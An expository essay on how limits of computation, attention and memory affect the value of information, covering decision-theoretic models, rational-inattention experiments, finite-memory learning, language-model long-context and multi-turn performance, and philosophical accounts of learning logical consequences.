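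Under this definition, even advice about methods has a value. Suppose a person is asked whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns 10, a wrong one loses 10 and passing earns 1. Someone offers to name a program that always answers correctly before the deadline. If the numbers are drawn uniformly from those below 2⁴⁰, fewer than 4 in 100 are prime. Always answering "not prime" already earns more than 9 on average, so the advice is worth less than 1. If primes and composites are equally likely, a person with no good test can expect little more than the 1 they get for passing, and Halpern and Pass put the value of the advice close to 9. The value of the advice therefore depends on how well the person can do without it.

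### Half the combination of a safe

A safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits, so there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible combinations. The agent has time to try 2²⁰ of them (slightly over a million), so it has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of opening the safe and an expected payoff of about $0.95.

Someone now offers to reveal the first 20 digits. With these known, only 2²⁰ combinations remain, and the agent has time to try them all, so the expected payoff rises to $1,000,000. The digits themselves give the agent no information about the secret, and each of the 1,000 numbers keeps a probability of 0.001. A calculation based only on the agent's credences about the secret therefore gives the offer a value of zero.

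Each digit halves the number of combinations left and so doubles the chance of success. The first digit is worth about 95 cents and the twentieth is worth $500,000, although each removes one bit of uncertainty. A twenty-first digit would add nothing, unless the agent also valued the time it saved.

The example does not fully separate thinking from finding things out, because the digits are facts about the lock, and an ideal reasoner allowed only 2²⁰ tries would pay for them too. If the combination were instead the smaller prime factor of a number printed on the door, an ideal reasoner would open the safe at the first attempt, while a limited one might still pay almost $1,000,000 for a hint. Halpern and Pass also mention ordinary purchases of this kind, such as companies paying to learn a faster manufacturing process and people buying books on speed-reading.

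### The value of conversation

A receiver who can ask questions can get more from an informant than one who can't. Suppose an agent earns 100 for correctly guessing a whole number between 1 and 100, and nothing for a wrong guess. Without help, the agent can expect to earn 1. If an informant will answer seven yes/no questions, the agent can halve the range with each question, starting with whether the number is greater than 50. Seven answers are always enough, since 2⁷ is 128. The conversation raises the agent's expected earnings from 1 to 100, so it is worth 99.

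Halpern and Pass define the computational value of conversation with an informant I as

sup_M E[u_{I,M}] − sup_M E[u_{⊥,M}]

where ⊥ is an informant who stays silent. The program M must decide what to ask, interpret the replies and choose the final action, and the agent pays for all of this. They have to pick M before the conversation starts, so they can't choose a different program for each set of replies. As long as ignoring the informant costs nothing, the value can't be negative.

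Another informant might know the same number but first send the product of two large primes, and reveal the number only if the agent can factor the product. This conversation is also worth 99 to an agent who can compute without cost, but it is worth little or nothing to one who finds factoring hard. Without computing costs, the value of a conversation equals the value of the best transcript the agent could obtain by choosing what to say. When computing has a cost, the agent may know that an excellent transcript exists, but working out their own side of it may take more computing than the transcript is worth.

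### Conversations that give nothing away

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. For example, the prover can show that a number is the product of two primes without revealing the primes. To show that the verifier learns nothing else, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that produces the verifier's side of the conversation without the prover's help.

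A standard example uses two large network diagrams, G₀ and G₁. The prover claims that they are the same network with its points numbered differently. In each round, the prover renumbers G₀ at random and sends the result, H. The verifier then tosses a coin to choose one of the two diagrams and asks the prover to show how H matches it. If the claim is true, the prover can always answer. If it is false, H can match only one of the diagrams, so the prover fails at least half the time. After twenty rounds, a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of passing every round.

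The simulator picks G₀ or G₁ at random, renumbers it to get H, and then checks which diagram the verifier would ask about on receiving H. If the verifier would ask about the one it picked, the simulator already has the answer and keeps the round. Otherwise it restarts the round. When the two diagrams are the same network, H is equally likely to have come from either one, so the simulator succeeds half the time and needs two attempts per round on average. Its transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so the verifier can't get anything from a real transcript that they couldn't get from one they made up. The real conversation is convincing only because the prover had to send H before hearing the question.

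Halpern and Pass relate the value of a conversation to the value of a faster computer. A proof system has precision p if, whenever a verifier reaches some view of the conversation in time t, a simulator can reproduce that view without the prover in time p(n, t), where n is the length of the claim. They prove that talking to the prover in such a system is worth no more than the corresponding speed-up. If p(n, t) is 2t, for example, the conversation is worth no more than doubling the speed of the verifier's computer.

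The reasoning is roughly as follows. Any program that talks to the prover and then acts can use the simulator instead. It takes the same actions with the same probabilities, and if it originally used t units of computation in total, it now uses at most p(n, t). With a computer fast enough to do p(n, t) units in the time the original computer takes to do t, the agent does at least as well alone.

The theorem assumes that agents already know the claim is true, which is the only thing the proof is meant to teach them. It also assumes that they know what every program outputs and how much computation it uses, and that they never prefer to compute more. It doesn't cover a receiver who had never thought of running the simulator. The bound is also weak when p grows quickly, because a huge speed-up could be very valuable.

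### When it pays to stop listening

According to Good's theorem, it is irrational for an ideal reasoner to turn away free, relevant evidence. This changes if taking in each item requires even a little effort. Halpern and Pass consider an agent who must guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at first. The agent can read a series of independent signals, each correct with the same probability, which is above one half. A correct guess earns 1, and each signal the agent reads reduces the payoff by a small amount c, which represents the effort of reading an article or watching a film attentively.

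Suppose each signal is correct with probability 0.7, reading it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.02, and the agent can decide after each one whether to continue. The best plan is to stop when one answer leads by a certain number of signals.

| Stop when one answer leads by | Chance of guessing correctly | Average number of signals read | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 | 0.78 |
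| 3 | 93% | 6.4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 | 0.78 |

The agent should stop at a lead of three. Waiting for a lead of four would raise the chance of being right by about 4 percentage points, but would take three more signals on average, at a cost of about 0.06. After stopping, the agent ignores all later signals, including any that would have changed their mind. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to early evidence, and that many seem to ignore new information once they are confident enough. In this model, the same behaviour is optimal because attention is costly.

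Polarization follows if two agents start in slightly different places. Suppose Ana has already read one signal for no, and Ben one signal for yes. Both then receive the same six signals in the same order, two for no followed by four for yes. After the second of these, Ana's signals favour no by three, so she stops. Ben's favour no by only one, so he reads on, and after the sixth they favour yes by three. Each is now 93 per cent confident, but in opposite answers. If Ana had read everything, she would lean towards yes too.

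This explains why two people who update correctly can reach very different conclusions from shared evidence, but not why someone who reads all of it might count each item as support for what they already think. Psychologists also include that behaviour in confirmation bias. Economists have derived similar effects from limits on memory.

The same reasoning applies to examining options. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. They suggested that someone fairly content with their plan may reasonably decide not to study the alternatives. They also found that people are sometimes more likely to keep what they have when there are more alternatives. Halpern and Pass can reproduce this in their model by adding a set-up cost that grows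 with the number of options. But they chose that cost to fit the finding, which makes it only weak evidence for the model.

### The cost of deciding how to think

An agent in this model picks the program with the highest expected utility, and the model ignores the effort of picking it. Halpern and Pass (2014) say in *Algorithmic Rationality*, a companion paper on games, that they also leave out the effort of working out which program is best. They consider this appropriate for people with enough experience to know how each program behaves on the inputs that matter. Someone facing a new kind of problem lacks that experience. The model can allow for their uncertainty, but Savage's worry about accounting for the effort of thinking now applies to the choice of program, because the model still assumes that they can calculate every program's expected utility, which may be harder than the original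 problem.

Even a single message can be too hard to interpret. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a receiver who knows exactly how a sender produces messages but has no table of how likely each message is in each state. An investor who understands a firm's accounting rules but sees only its final report may be in this position. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast procedure always finds the best action, unless one action is best in every state and the receiver can ignore the message. This holds even when the sender has only two possible messages.

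In the proof, Liu uses a logical formula to construct a sender whose message favours one action if more than half of all possible inputs satisfy the formula, and another if not. A receiver who always chose correctly would be solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. Settling for a nearly optimal action doesn't help if the guarantee must hold after every message, because no fast procedure can then guarantee the receiver more than they could get by ignoring the message.

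These results cover the worst case, where one procedure must work for every possible sender. The problem is easier if the receiver can tolerate occasional failures and the sender has a limited number of possible messages. The receiver can then simulate the sender many times, count how often each state leads to the message, and act on the counts. This may be enough for many ordinary messages.

Choosing whom to listen to is also difficult. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask how much a piece of information could be worth to someone who doesn't yet know what decisions they will use it for. Their measure is the largest factor by which the information could multiply the expected payoff, over all possible non-negative payoffs. For a buyer who can't tell a good used car from an equally likely bad one, an inspection can at most double the expected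 payoff. In general, finding this factor for complete information is NP-complete, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. The problem becomes tractable when no more than a few situations look alike to the agent at a time. Under a standard assumption, finding the factor for a perfect memory is even harder.

Advice can reduce this search. Halpern and Pass note that if someone recommends a program, the cost function can include the effort of looking for a better one. Following the recommendation is then rational even when a better program exists, as long as the improvement would be smaller than the cost of finding it.

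## How attention and memory limit what is taken in

A letter can contain everything its reader needs and still have no effect, because the reader skims it or forgets it before the time comes to act. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory, now known as rational inattention, that helps explain why people skim. It assumes that they have far more information available than they can process, and that they choose what to process with their later decisions in mind. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews later research on the theory, which covers pricing, investment, hiring and voting.

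### Choosing what to notice

Halpern and Pass subtracted a fixed amount from their reader's utility for each signal. Sims instead limited how much information the receiver can take in, measured by Shannon's mutual information. Let x be the state of the world and y the action the receiver takes. The receiver may attend to x in any way, as long as I(y; x) ≤ k, where k is their capacity in bits. Noticing a difference that doesn't affect the action would waste capacity, so what the receiver takes in amounts to a recommendation. An employer who reads a long application only to decide whether to hire the applicant takes in little more than "yes" or "no".

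Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and a driver gains equally from a correct guess in either case. The driver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the guess is right with probability q, the uncertainty that remains is at most

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

so the driver must have taken in at least 1 − h(q) bits. The best accuracy that a capacity of k allows is therefore the q at which 1 − h(q) = k.

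| Capacity in bits | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 100% |

A longer report won't help a driver who already has one that settles the question, because accuracy then depends only on k. A small amount of attention improves accuracy considerably, since near q = 1/2 the information needed grows with the square of the gain in accuracy. The first hundredth of a bit adds six percentage points, while the last half bit adds eleven.

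Many later models replace the cap with a price, λ, for each unit of information. If a correct guess earns r, raising q slightly earns r times the rise. It costs λ ln(q/(1 − q)) times the rise, with information in natural logarithms instead of bits. The driver does best where the two are equal:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = r/λ

The effort that attention takes also determines when the driver won't look at all. If an undecided driver would put in enough effort to be right 80 per cent of the time, a driver who is already 85 per cent sure ignores the report, even if it is true and easy to find.

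This receiver can take in only a limited amount of information but is otherwise an ideal reasoner, with no limit on what it can work out. Because the theory allows signals of any form, someone looking at a six-hundred-digit product of two primes could use two bits of attention to learn the last digit of the smaller prime, even though nobody can read that digit off the page.

### An experiment with red and blue balls

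In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students a screen of 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red with equal probability. The students chose the action they thought matched the number. They had no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, but very few did. A correct choice earned between 5 and 95 points, which raised the chance of winning $40. Fifty-two people each answered 50 questions at each of four reward levels.

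Average accuracy rose from 67 per cent at the lowest reward to 75 per cent at the highest. It would not have risen at all if people had a fixed limit on how much information they could take in. It would have risen much more if each unit of information took the same effort, because the log-odds of a correct answer would then grow in proportion to the reward. Someone who was right 67 per cent of the time for 5 points would make about one mistake in 700,000 for 95 points.

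Averaging over people who need different amounts of effort to take in information can exaggerate this discrepancy, but it also appears within individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons, each of one person's accuracy at two rewards. In 66 of them, accuracy responded to the reward significantly less than a constant effort per unit of information predicts, and in 8 it responded significantly more.

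Mutual information also does not depend on how similar two states look. In another test, the number of red balls varied more widely around 50, and the right action depended only on which half of the range the number fell in. The constant-price model predicts as many mistakes at 51 as at 60, since the payoffs are the same, but people made more mistakes near 50.

The broader idea that people adjust their attention did better. In one test by Dean and Neligh, 28 people could take a sure 50 points or a second option that paid slightly more if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. When there were 51, they chose the second option 28 per cent of the time. That share rose to 56 per cent when a third option was added, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. The third option made it worth looking closely, and people who did could see when the second was best. If the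 amount of attention were fixed, adding an option could not make people choose an existing one more often.

The experiments also give some support to the claim that confident people stop looking. Dean and Neligh raised the prior probability of one answer and used each person's earlier choices to predict who would stop. Around 30 per cent of those predicted to stop always chose the likelier answer, compared with at most 13 per cent of the others. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but most of the people predicted to stop kept looking.

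### A memory with three states

Someone who notices a message must also remember it. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an agent who receives an endless series of independent signals about which of two hypotheses is true, but whose memory has only m states. A fixed rule moves the agent between states after each signal, and the agent's guess depends only on the current state. If the hypotheses are equally likely and each signal is correct with probability ρ, the long-run accuracy can approach but not exceed

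1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(m − 1))

If each signal is correct two times in three, a reasoner with two memory states can be right at most 67 per cent of the time, however many signals it receives. The limit is 80 per cent with three states and 94 per cent with five. An ideal reasoner would approach certainty as the signals accumulated.

A small automaton can get close to the limit. Suppose someone hears one opinion a day about a restaurant, and each opinion is correct with probability 2/3. Their memory can hold only "good", "bad" or "unsure". When unsure, they move to whichever state the next opinion supports. When in "good", they stay there after a favourable opinion and return to "unsure" with probability g after an unfavourable one. The rule for "bad" is the same with the opinions reversed. If they have to decide while unsure, they guess at random.

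Suppose the restaurant really is good, and let G, U and B be the shares of days they spend in "good", "unsure" and "bad". Over a long period, moves in each direction between two neighbouring states must balance:

(2/3) U = (1/3) g G

(1/3) U = (2/3) g B

So G = 2U/g and B = U/(2g). They spend four times as many days in "good" as in "bad", whatever g is, because they hear twice as many opinions that could move them out of "bad". g affects how often they are unsure.

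| Chance of responding to a contrary opinion (g) | Days spent unsure | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 79% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 80% |
| 0 | None | 67% |

A person becomes more accurate by ignoring more contrary opinions, as long as they don't ignore all of them. Accuracy improves as g shrinks but drops at g = 0, because the person then keeps the first opinion they hear forever. No rule is therefore best, but a small enough g above zero brings accuracy as close to 80 per cent as desired.

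The person responds at random because counting contrary opinions would take more memory. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any memory size there are problems where every deterministic rule with that much memory does hardly better than a coin toss, while a randomised rule with only two memory states is almost always right.

In Wilson (2014), *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, an agent with limited memory receives a series of signals that has a fixed chance of ending after each one, and must act when it ends. If that chance is small, the agent should ignore nearly all signals while in either of its two extreme memory states. When signals differ in strength, Wilson shows that the agent should respond only to the strongest signal on each side. A long run of mild evidence may therefore have no effect on the agent, even if together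 it would convince an ideal reasoner.

Wilson uses the model to explain a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same studies. Each group became more convinced of its original view. In the model, the beliefs of two agents with four memory states can also move further apart after the same signals if the agents start on opposite sides of the middle. But the rule they follow is best for a long series of signals and may do badly in a short one. The explanation therefore works only if people in the brief experiment were following a rule suited to a lifetime of evidence.

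Three memory states can store about 1.6 bits, but someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has only about 0.28 bits of information about whether the restaurant is good. They have enough memory to store the answer, but not enough to work it out from the opinions. A friend with a better memory who had heard the same opinions could tell them the answer, which would take only one bit to store.

*Optimally Imprecise Memory* (2022) models forecasters whose memory has no fixed size but carries a penalty that grows with its complexity. The model predicts that they will over-react to news, and that they will disagree with each other even after seeing identical data.

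### Long texts in a language model's context window

A language model keeps information in its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model learned before the conversation began. The context window holds the text the model can use while writing an answer, including the conversation so far. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

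Text in a model's context window stays available word for word, unlike the opinions about the restaurant, but models don't always use it. Earlier research found that they use evidence in the middle of a long text less well than evidence near the beginning or end. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and in Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers. On another set of questions, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 per cent at around 20,000.

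The effect of length is less clear in a test with much longer inputs. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about real-world networks, with other text such as essays or code added as a distraction. As inputs grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71 to 60 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 per cent at every length. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test may have been too small to confirm a real drop of 11 points.

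Harder questions cause a clearer decline. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, a 2026 study of models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, found that several did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, but that accuracy fell sharply as the tasks became harder. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models had to follow chains of deductions to a yes-or-no answer. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 and then declined, while Claude Opus 4.7 was close to guessing at a depth of 22. The inputs grew longer as the chains grew deeper, so the test can't separate the effects of length and depth. All the inputs fitted easily into the models' context windows, so the size of a window is a poor guide to how much a model can combine into one answer.

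### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model may also do worse when the same information arrives over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message is likely to say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

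"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, arithmetic and summarising. When the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, they scored on average 39 per cent lower than when they received it all at once. When the pieces came as a list in one message, the models scored about 95 per cent as high as with the whole instruction, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

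Each model tried each instruction ten times. Scores near the top of a model's range fell by 16 per cent on average, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models could often do the task, but not reliably. They tended to give a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their mistakes.

Repeating the instructions helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 per cent with the list, 59 per cent when the pieces came separately, and 77 per cent when a final message then repeated every piece. That message contained everything in the list, so the earlier conversation must have caused the remaining loss. GPT-4o therefore lacks what Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, since it did worse with the extra text than without it.

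In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Splitting the instructions still lowered scores, measured from 0 to 1, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, less than the 0.193 drop for the older GPT-4o. The experiment limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have affected some models more than others.

They also replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. This raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the instructions. Scores rose by 0.223 when the model had to issue commands to software tools, but fell by 0.133 for coding, perhaps because earlier drafts contained useful work. In a smaller test, replacements as long as the original replies helped just as much, so the gain did not come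 simply from shortening the conversation.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a lack of ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. *Found in Conversation* (2026) offers evidence that models have the ability but don't use it. Its training method teaches a model to wait for the full instruction, then answer as if it had all come in a single message. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. The test used only about 100 instructions per task, but the gain is much larger than the margin of error.

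These experiments compare each model with itself, so they can't show whether people would cope better with the same series of messages.

### Facts trained into the weights

Models can also have trouble using facts learned in training because of the order in which those facts were stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the training data as sentences about invented celebrities. Some gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", while others, about different people, gave the description first. A model that has learned to name Barrington's film when given her name may still be unable to name the film's director.

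*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. When a sentence names a director before the film, a model that learns to predict each word from the words before it practices going from the name to the film, but not from the film to the name. Reversing such a sentence takes almost no computation, unlike inverting a one-way function.

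Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most things are mentioned rarely. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one direction. They also trained models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and these models did far better on reversal tasks with the same amount of computing. All these results date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how often current models fail in this way.

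What a model infers from a fact can depend on where the fact is stored. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models information either in the context window or through fine-tuning (further training of the weights), then tested what the models could infer from it. They designed the information so that the models could not have learned it earlier. In some cases, models generalised better when the information was in the context window.

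This suggested that trainers could improve fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from the information while it is in the context window, then adding those inferences to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues found that this improved what the models could infer after fine-tuning.

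## Learning a logical consequence from someone else

Lampinen and colleagues found that adding inferences to their training data helped, even though those inferences already followed from facts in the data. People benefit in the same way when someone points out a consequence of what they believe. It is not obvious how, because if the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, someone who accepts the premises seems to have nothing left to learn.

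Parikh traces the puzzle to Plato's *Meno*. Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 and asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy suggests 4, which gives an area of 16 instead of 8, and then 3, which gives 9. Socrates proposes the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees. Socrates concludes that the boy already had the answer in him. Parikh notes that this would make deduction unnecessary, yet Socrates used deduction to convince the boy.

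Suppose a carpenter has to make a square tabletop with twice the area of an old one. A customer tells her to use the old top's diagonal as the side of the new one, but gives no proof. The carpenter could have worked this out from the geometry she knows, but she never has. The main replies to the puzzle differ in what they imply about her.

### Sentences, impossible worlds and depth

Parikh replies that people who have a language believe sentences, and may accept one sentence while rejecting an equivalent one. A person's belief state can change when she witnesses an event, hears a sentence or makes a deduction. The carpenter hears a sentence, adds it to those she accepts, and uses it when she needs it for her plan. A colleague who had proved the result would accept the same sentence after deducing it. The difference between them would appear only later, for example if the customer wanted three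 times the area and the colleague could adapt the proof.

In 1975 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, to the possible-worlds picture of knowledge. The logician Veikko Rantala made one version of the idea precise, using worlds whose contents can change while someone examines them, so that a contradiction shows up only if the examination goes on long enough. Before the customer speaks, the carpenter has not ruled out an impossible world where the axioms of geometry hold but the diagonal gives the wrong area. The customer's remark rules it out, just as a radio announcement rules out worlds where a bridge is open.

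However, the remark may rule out too few worlds. If impossible worlds can be illogical in any way, then in some of the remaining ones the theorem is true but its simplest consequences are false. The carpenter would then know the theorem without knowing what it implies for a tabletop one metre wide.

Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* models agents who have limited mental capacity and use up some of it each time they apply a rule of inference. Suppose Alice knows that any card with an even number on one side is red on the other. One card shows an 8, and another shows brown. She can infer that the first card is red on the back and that the second has no even number, but experiments suggest that people find the second kind of inference harder. Alice may lack the capacity for it, or may not know the rule. In the model, teaching her the rule makes the inference available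 but doesn't reduce the capacity it requires. Telling her the conclusion would save her the effort, but only for this card.

Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi measure how informative a deduction is by its depth, the number of assumptions the reasoner must nest inside one another to reach the conclusion. The levels in the logic of Klassen and colleagues, from the example with Ann, Ben and the light, follow a similar idea. Someone who is told a deep conclusion gets at depth zero what would otherwise have taken many nested assumptions. But a chain of a thousand simple steps with no assumptions also has depth zero, so on this measure someone who is told its conclusion learns nothing, even though few people would have reached it themselves.

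Parikh doubts that a lack of awareness or computing time explains why someone doesn't know whether a single claim is true. Mathematicians are aware of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody knows whether it is true. If it is, some sound system of axioms includes it as an axiom and so proves it in one line. Measures of difficulty apply to whole families of questions, not to a single question like the carpenter's.

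### Beliefs in fragments

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) begins with a case in which someone can get an answer without a proof. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is clearly rational. But standard decision theory treats Watson as an ideal reasoner who already knows the answer, so it implies that looking is not worth even a tiny effort.

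Simply dropping the demand for coherence would go too far, since a rational person could then think "sunny and windy" more likely than "sunny". Nor can we demand coherence only for obvious inferences. Suppose that each sentence in a chain A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ obviously implies the next. If a credence function q respects each step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and so it also respects the inference from A₁ to Aₙ, which may be as hard as any theorem.

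Elga and Rayo therefore give each person several coherent credence functions, each of which guides the person in particular conditions. For example, someone may fail to complete the crossword entry "_ _ _ _ M T" and yet know, when asked, that "dreamt" is an English word ending in those letters. A person must be able to make each obvious inference when attending to the sentences involved, but there need not be any single condition in which they can make them all.

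In 1902, the logician Gottlob Frege learned a consequence of his own axioms from Bertrand Russell, who wrote to tell him that his system contained a contradiction. Frege already understood each of his axioms and each simple step from them. Russell drew his attention to the particular case where they conflict.

Watson can also work out a logical consequence without help. Moriarty offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence about the weather is true. Watson examines the sentence one part at a time, conditioning on what he notices at each step. He finds that the first half amounts to "it is sunny" and the second to "it is windy and not sunny". The two halves contradict each other, so he declines the bet. Choosing which part to examine next is a decision like any other, so a friend who told him to compare the two halves would save him some of the work.

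The note gives Watson outside evidence about which answer is right. It doesn't bring together pieces of the answer that he already has in mind, because he has no such pieces, or at least no time to find them. Elga and Rayo can treat the note as ordinary evidence because their account uses only possible worlds, including some where words such as "and" don't work in the standard way. On this account, Watson is partly uncertain about how the parts of a sentence combine.

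This seems to treat ignorance of logic as ignorance of language. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief depends on all of a person's dispositions, and that a mathematical belief can affect mainly what a person says without being about words. The reply is less convincing in the carpenter's case, because the carpenter would cut the wood differently after hearing the theorem.

### Uncertainty about necessary truths

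None of these replies settles how confident a person should be in a claim they can't yet prove. The usual argument for coherent credences is that incoherent ones leave a person open to a Dutch book, a set of bets on which they lose money whatever happens. In Parikh's example, Carol has credence 0.3 in each of two claims but 0.8 that at least one is true. An opponent bets her $3 on each claim and $2 against "at least one". Each bet has a $10 pot, so the opponent ends up at least $2 ahead in every case.

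By the same argument, anyone less than certain of a theorem is irrational, because an opponent who knows the theorem can buy bets on it from them at a price below the guaranteed payout. Ian Hacking answered in 1967 that a sure loss should count against someone only if they could see it coming. The relevant worlds are the "personally possible" ones, meaning those the person has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means.

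*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops this into an account of learning. Suppose someone has credences in A, B and C but hasn't noticed that C is the claim "A or B". All eight combinations of true and false are then personally possible for them.

| What the person has learned | Combinations left | What their credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | No constraint beyond lying between 0 and 1 |
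| C is "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as likely as A and as B, and at most as likely as their sum |
| A and B are not both true | 3 | The credence in C is the sum of the other two |

If the credences after the second row are 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4, the person gives a weight of 1/6 to A and B both being true. Ruling this out and scaling up the remaining weights changes the credences to 1/10, 6/10 and 7/10. The person has learned a logical fact in the same way that an ideal reasoner learns a fact about the weather. The result is the same whether they worked through a truth table or accepted a logic tutor's word, as long as they rule out the same combinations.

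Dogramaci objects that this demands nothing of anyone, because for any claim, some person can't rule out that it's false. Pettigrew replies that different people must be certain of different things. Someone who has derived a law of logic many times has ruled out that it's false, even if a first-year student hasn't.

### Is 8051 prime?

Suppose someone has a few seconds to judge whether 8051 is prime. Roughly one in every ln N numbers near a large number N is prime, and ln 8051 is about 9. If the person treats 8051 as a typical number of its size, their credence that it is prime is about 0.11.

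They then notice that 8051 is odd, that its digits add up to 14, and that it doesn't end in 0 or 5, so it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Every prime of this size passes these tests, but only 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of all numbers do. So the share of primes among the numbers that pass is 0.11 × 15/4, or about 0.42.

An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time now says "composite", meaning not prime. By Bayes' rule the credence becomes

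(0.42 × 0.1) / (0.42 × 0.1 + 0.58 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07

The adviser has to be right 90 per cent of the time on primes and on composites separately, since someone who said "composite" about every number of this size would be right 89 per cent of the time without giving any evidence about a particular number. The adviser could also have named the factors, 83 and 97, which the person could check by multiplying.

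An ideal reasoner would have had a credence of 0 from the start, and conditioning on the test results would not have changed it. The person moved from 0.11 to 0.42 by thinking, without any new observation. I. J. Good called credences that change this way dynamic probabilities.

The last step looks more like ordinary conditioning, because the adviser's remark is an observation. But the calculation requires the probability that the adviser would say "composite" if 8051 were prime, and 8051 is not prime in any possible world. With Hacking's personally possible worlds, the person can assign this probability a value.

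The figures also depend on what the person notices. Someone who saw that 8051 is 90² − 7² would have the factors at once. Someone who tried dividing by one prime after another would grow more confident, wrongly, that 8051 is prime. After 22 failures, up to the prime 79, they could reason that of the numbers between 7,000 and 9,000 that pass all these tests, 217 are prime and only 8 are not. Their credence that 8051 is prime would be about 0.96 until they tried the next prime, 83, and found that it divides 8051.

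### Consequences of a new theory

Learning a consequence can also change beliefs about the physical world. Astronomers knew long before general relativity that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. The discovery that general relativity implied this shift counted as strong evidence for the theory. But conditioning on the shift itself would not have changed anyone's beliefs, because everyone was already certain of it.

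In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed that physicists learned a logical connection, namely that the theory implies the shift. Pettigrew points out that they need a separate credence in this connection. Learning the connection would have no effect if it only ruled out the case where the theory is true and the shift doesn't occur, because that case already had a credence of 0.

Suppose a physicist gives the theory a credence of 0.2. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the theory implies the shift if the theory is true, and a 0.3 probability if it is false. When she learns that the theory does imply the shift, she raises her credence in the theory to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or one third. A colleague's report of the result would have nearly the same effect if she fully trusted the colleague's mathematics.

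If she had given the connection the same probability whether the theory was true or false, her credence in the theory would have stayed at 0.2. Garber's proposal therefore shows how old evidence can support a theory, but not that it must. There is some reason to expect the two probabilities to differ, since only a false theory could imply a false orbit for Mercury.

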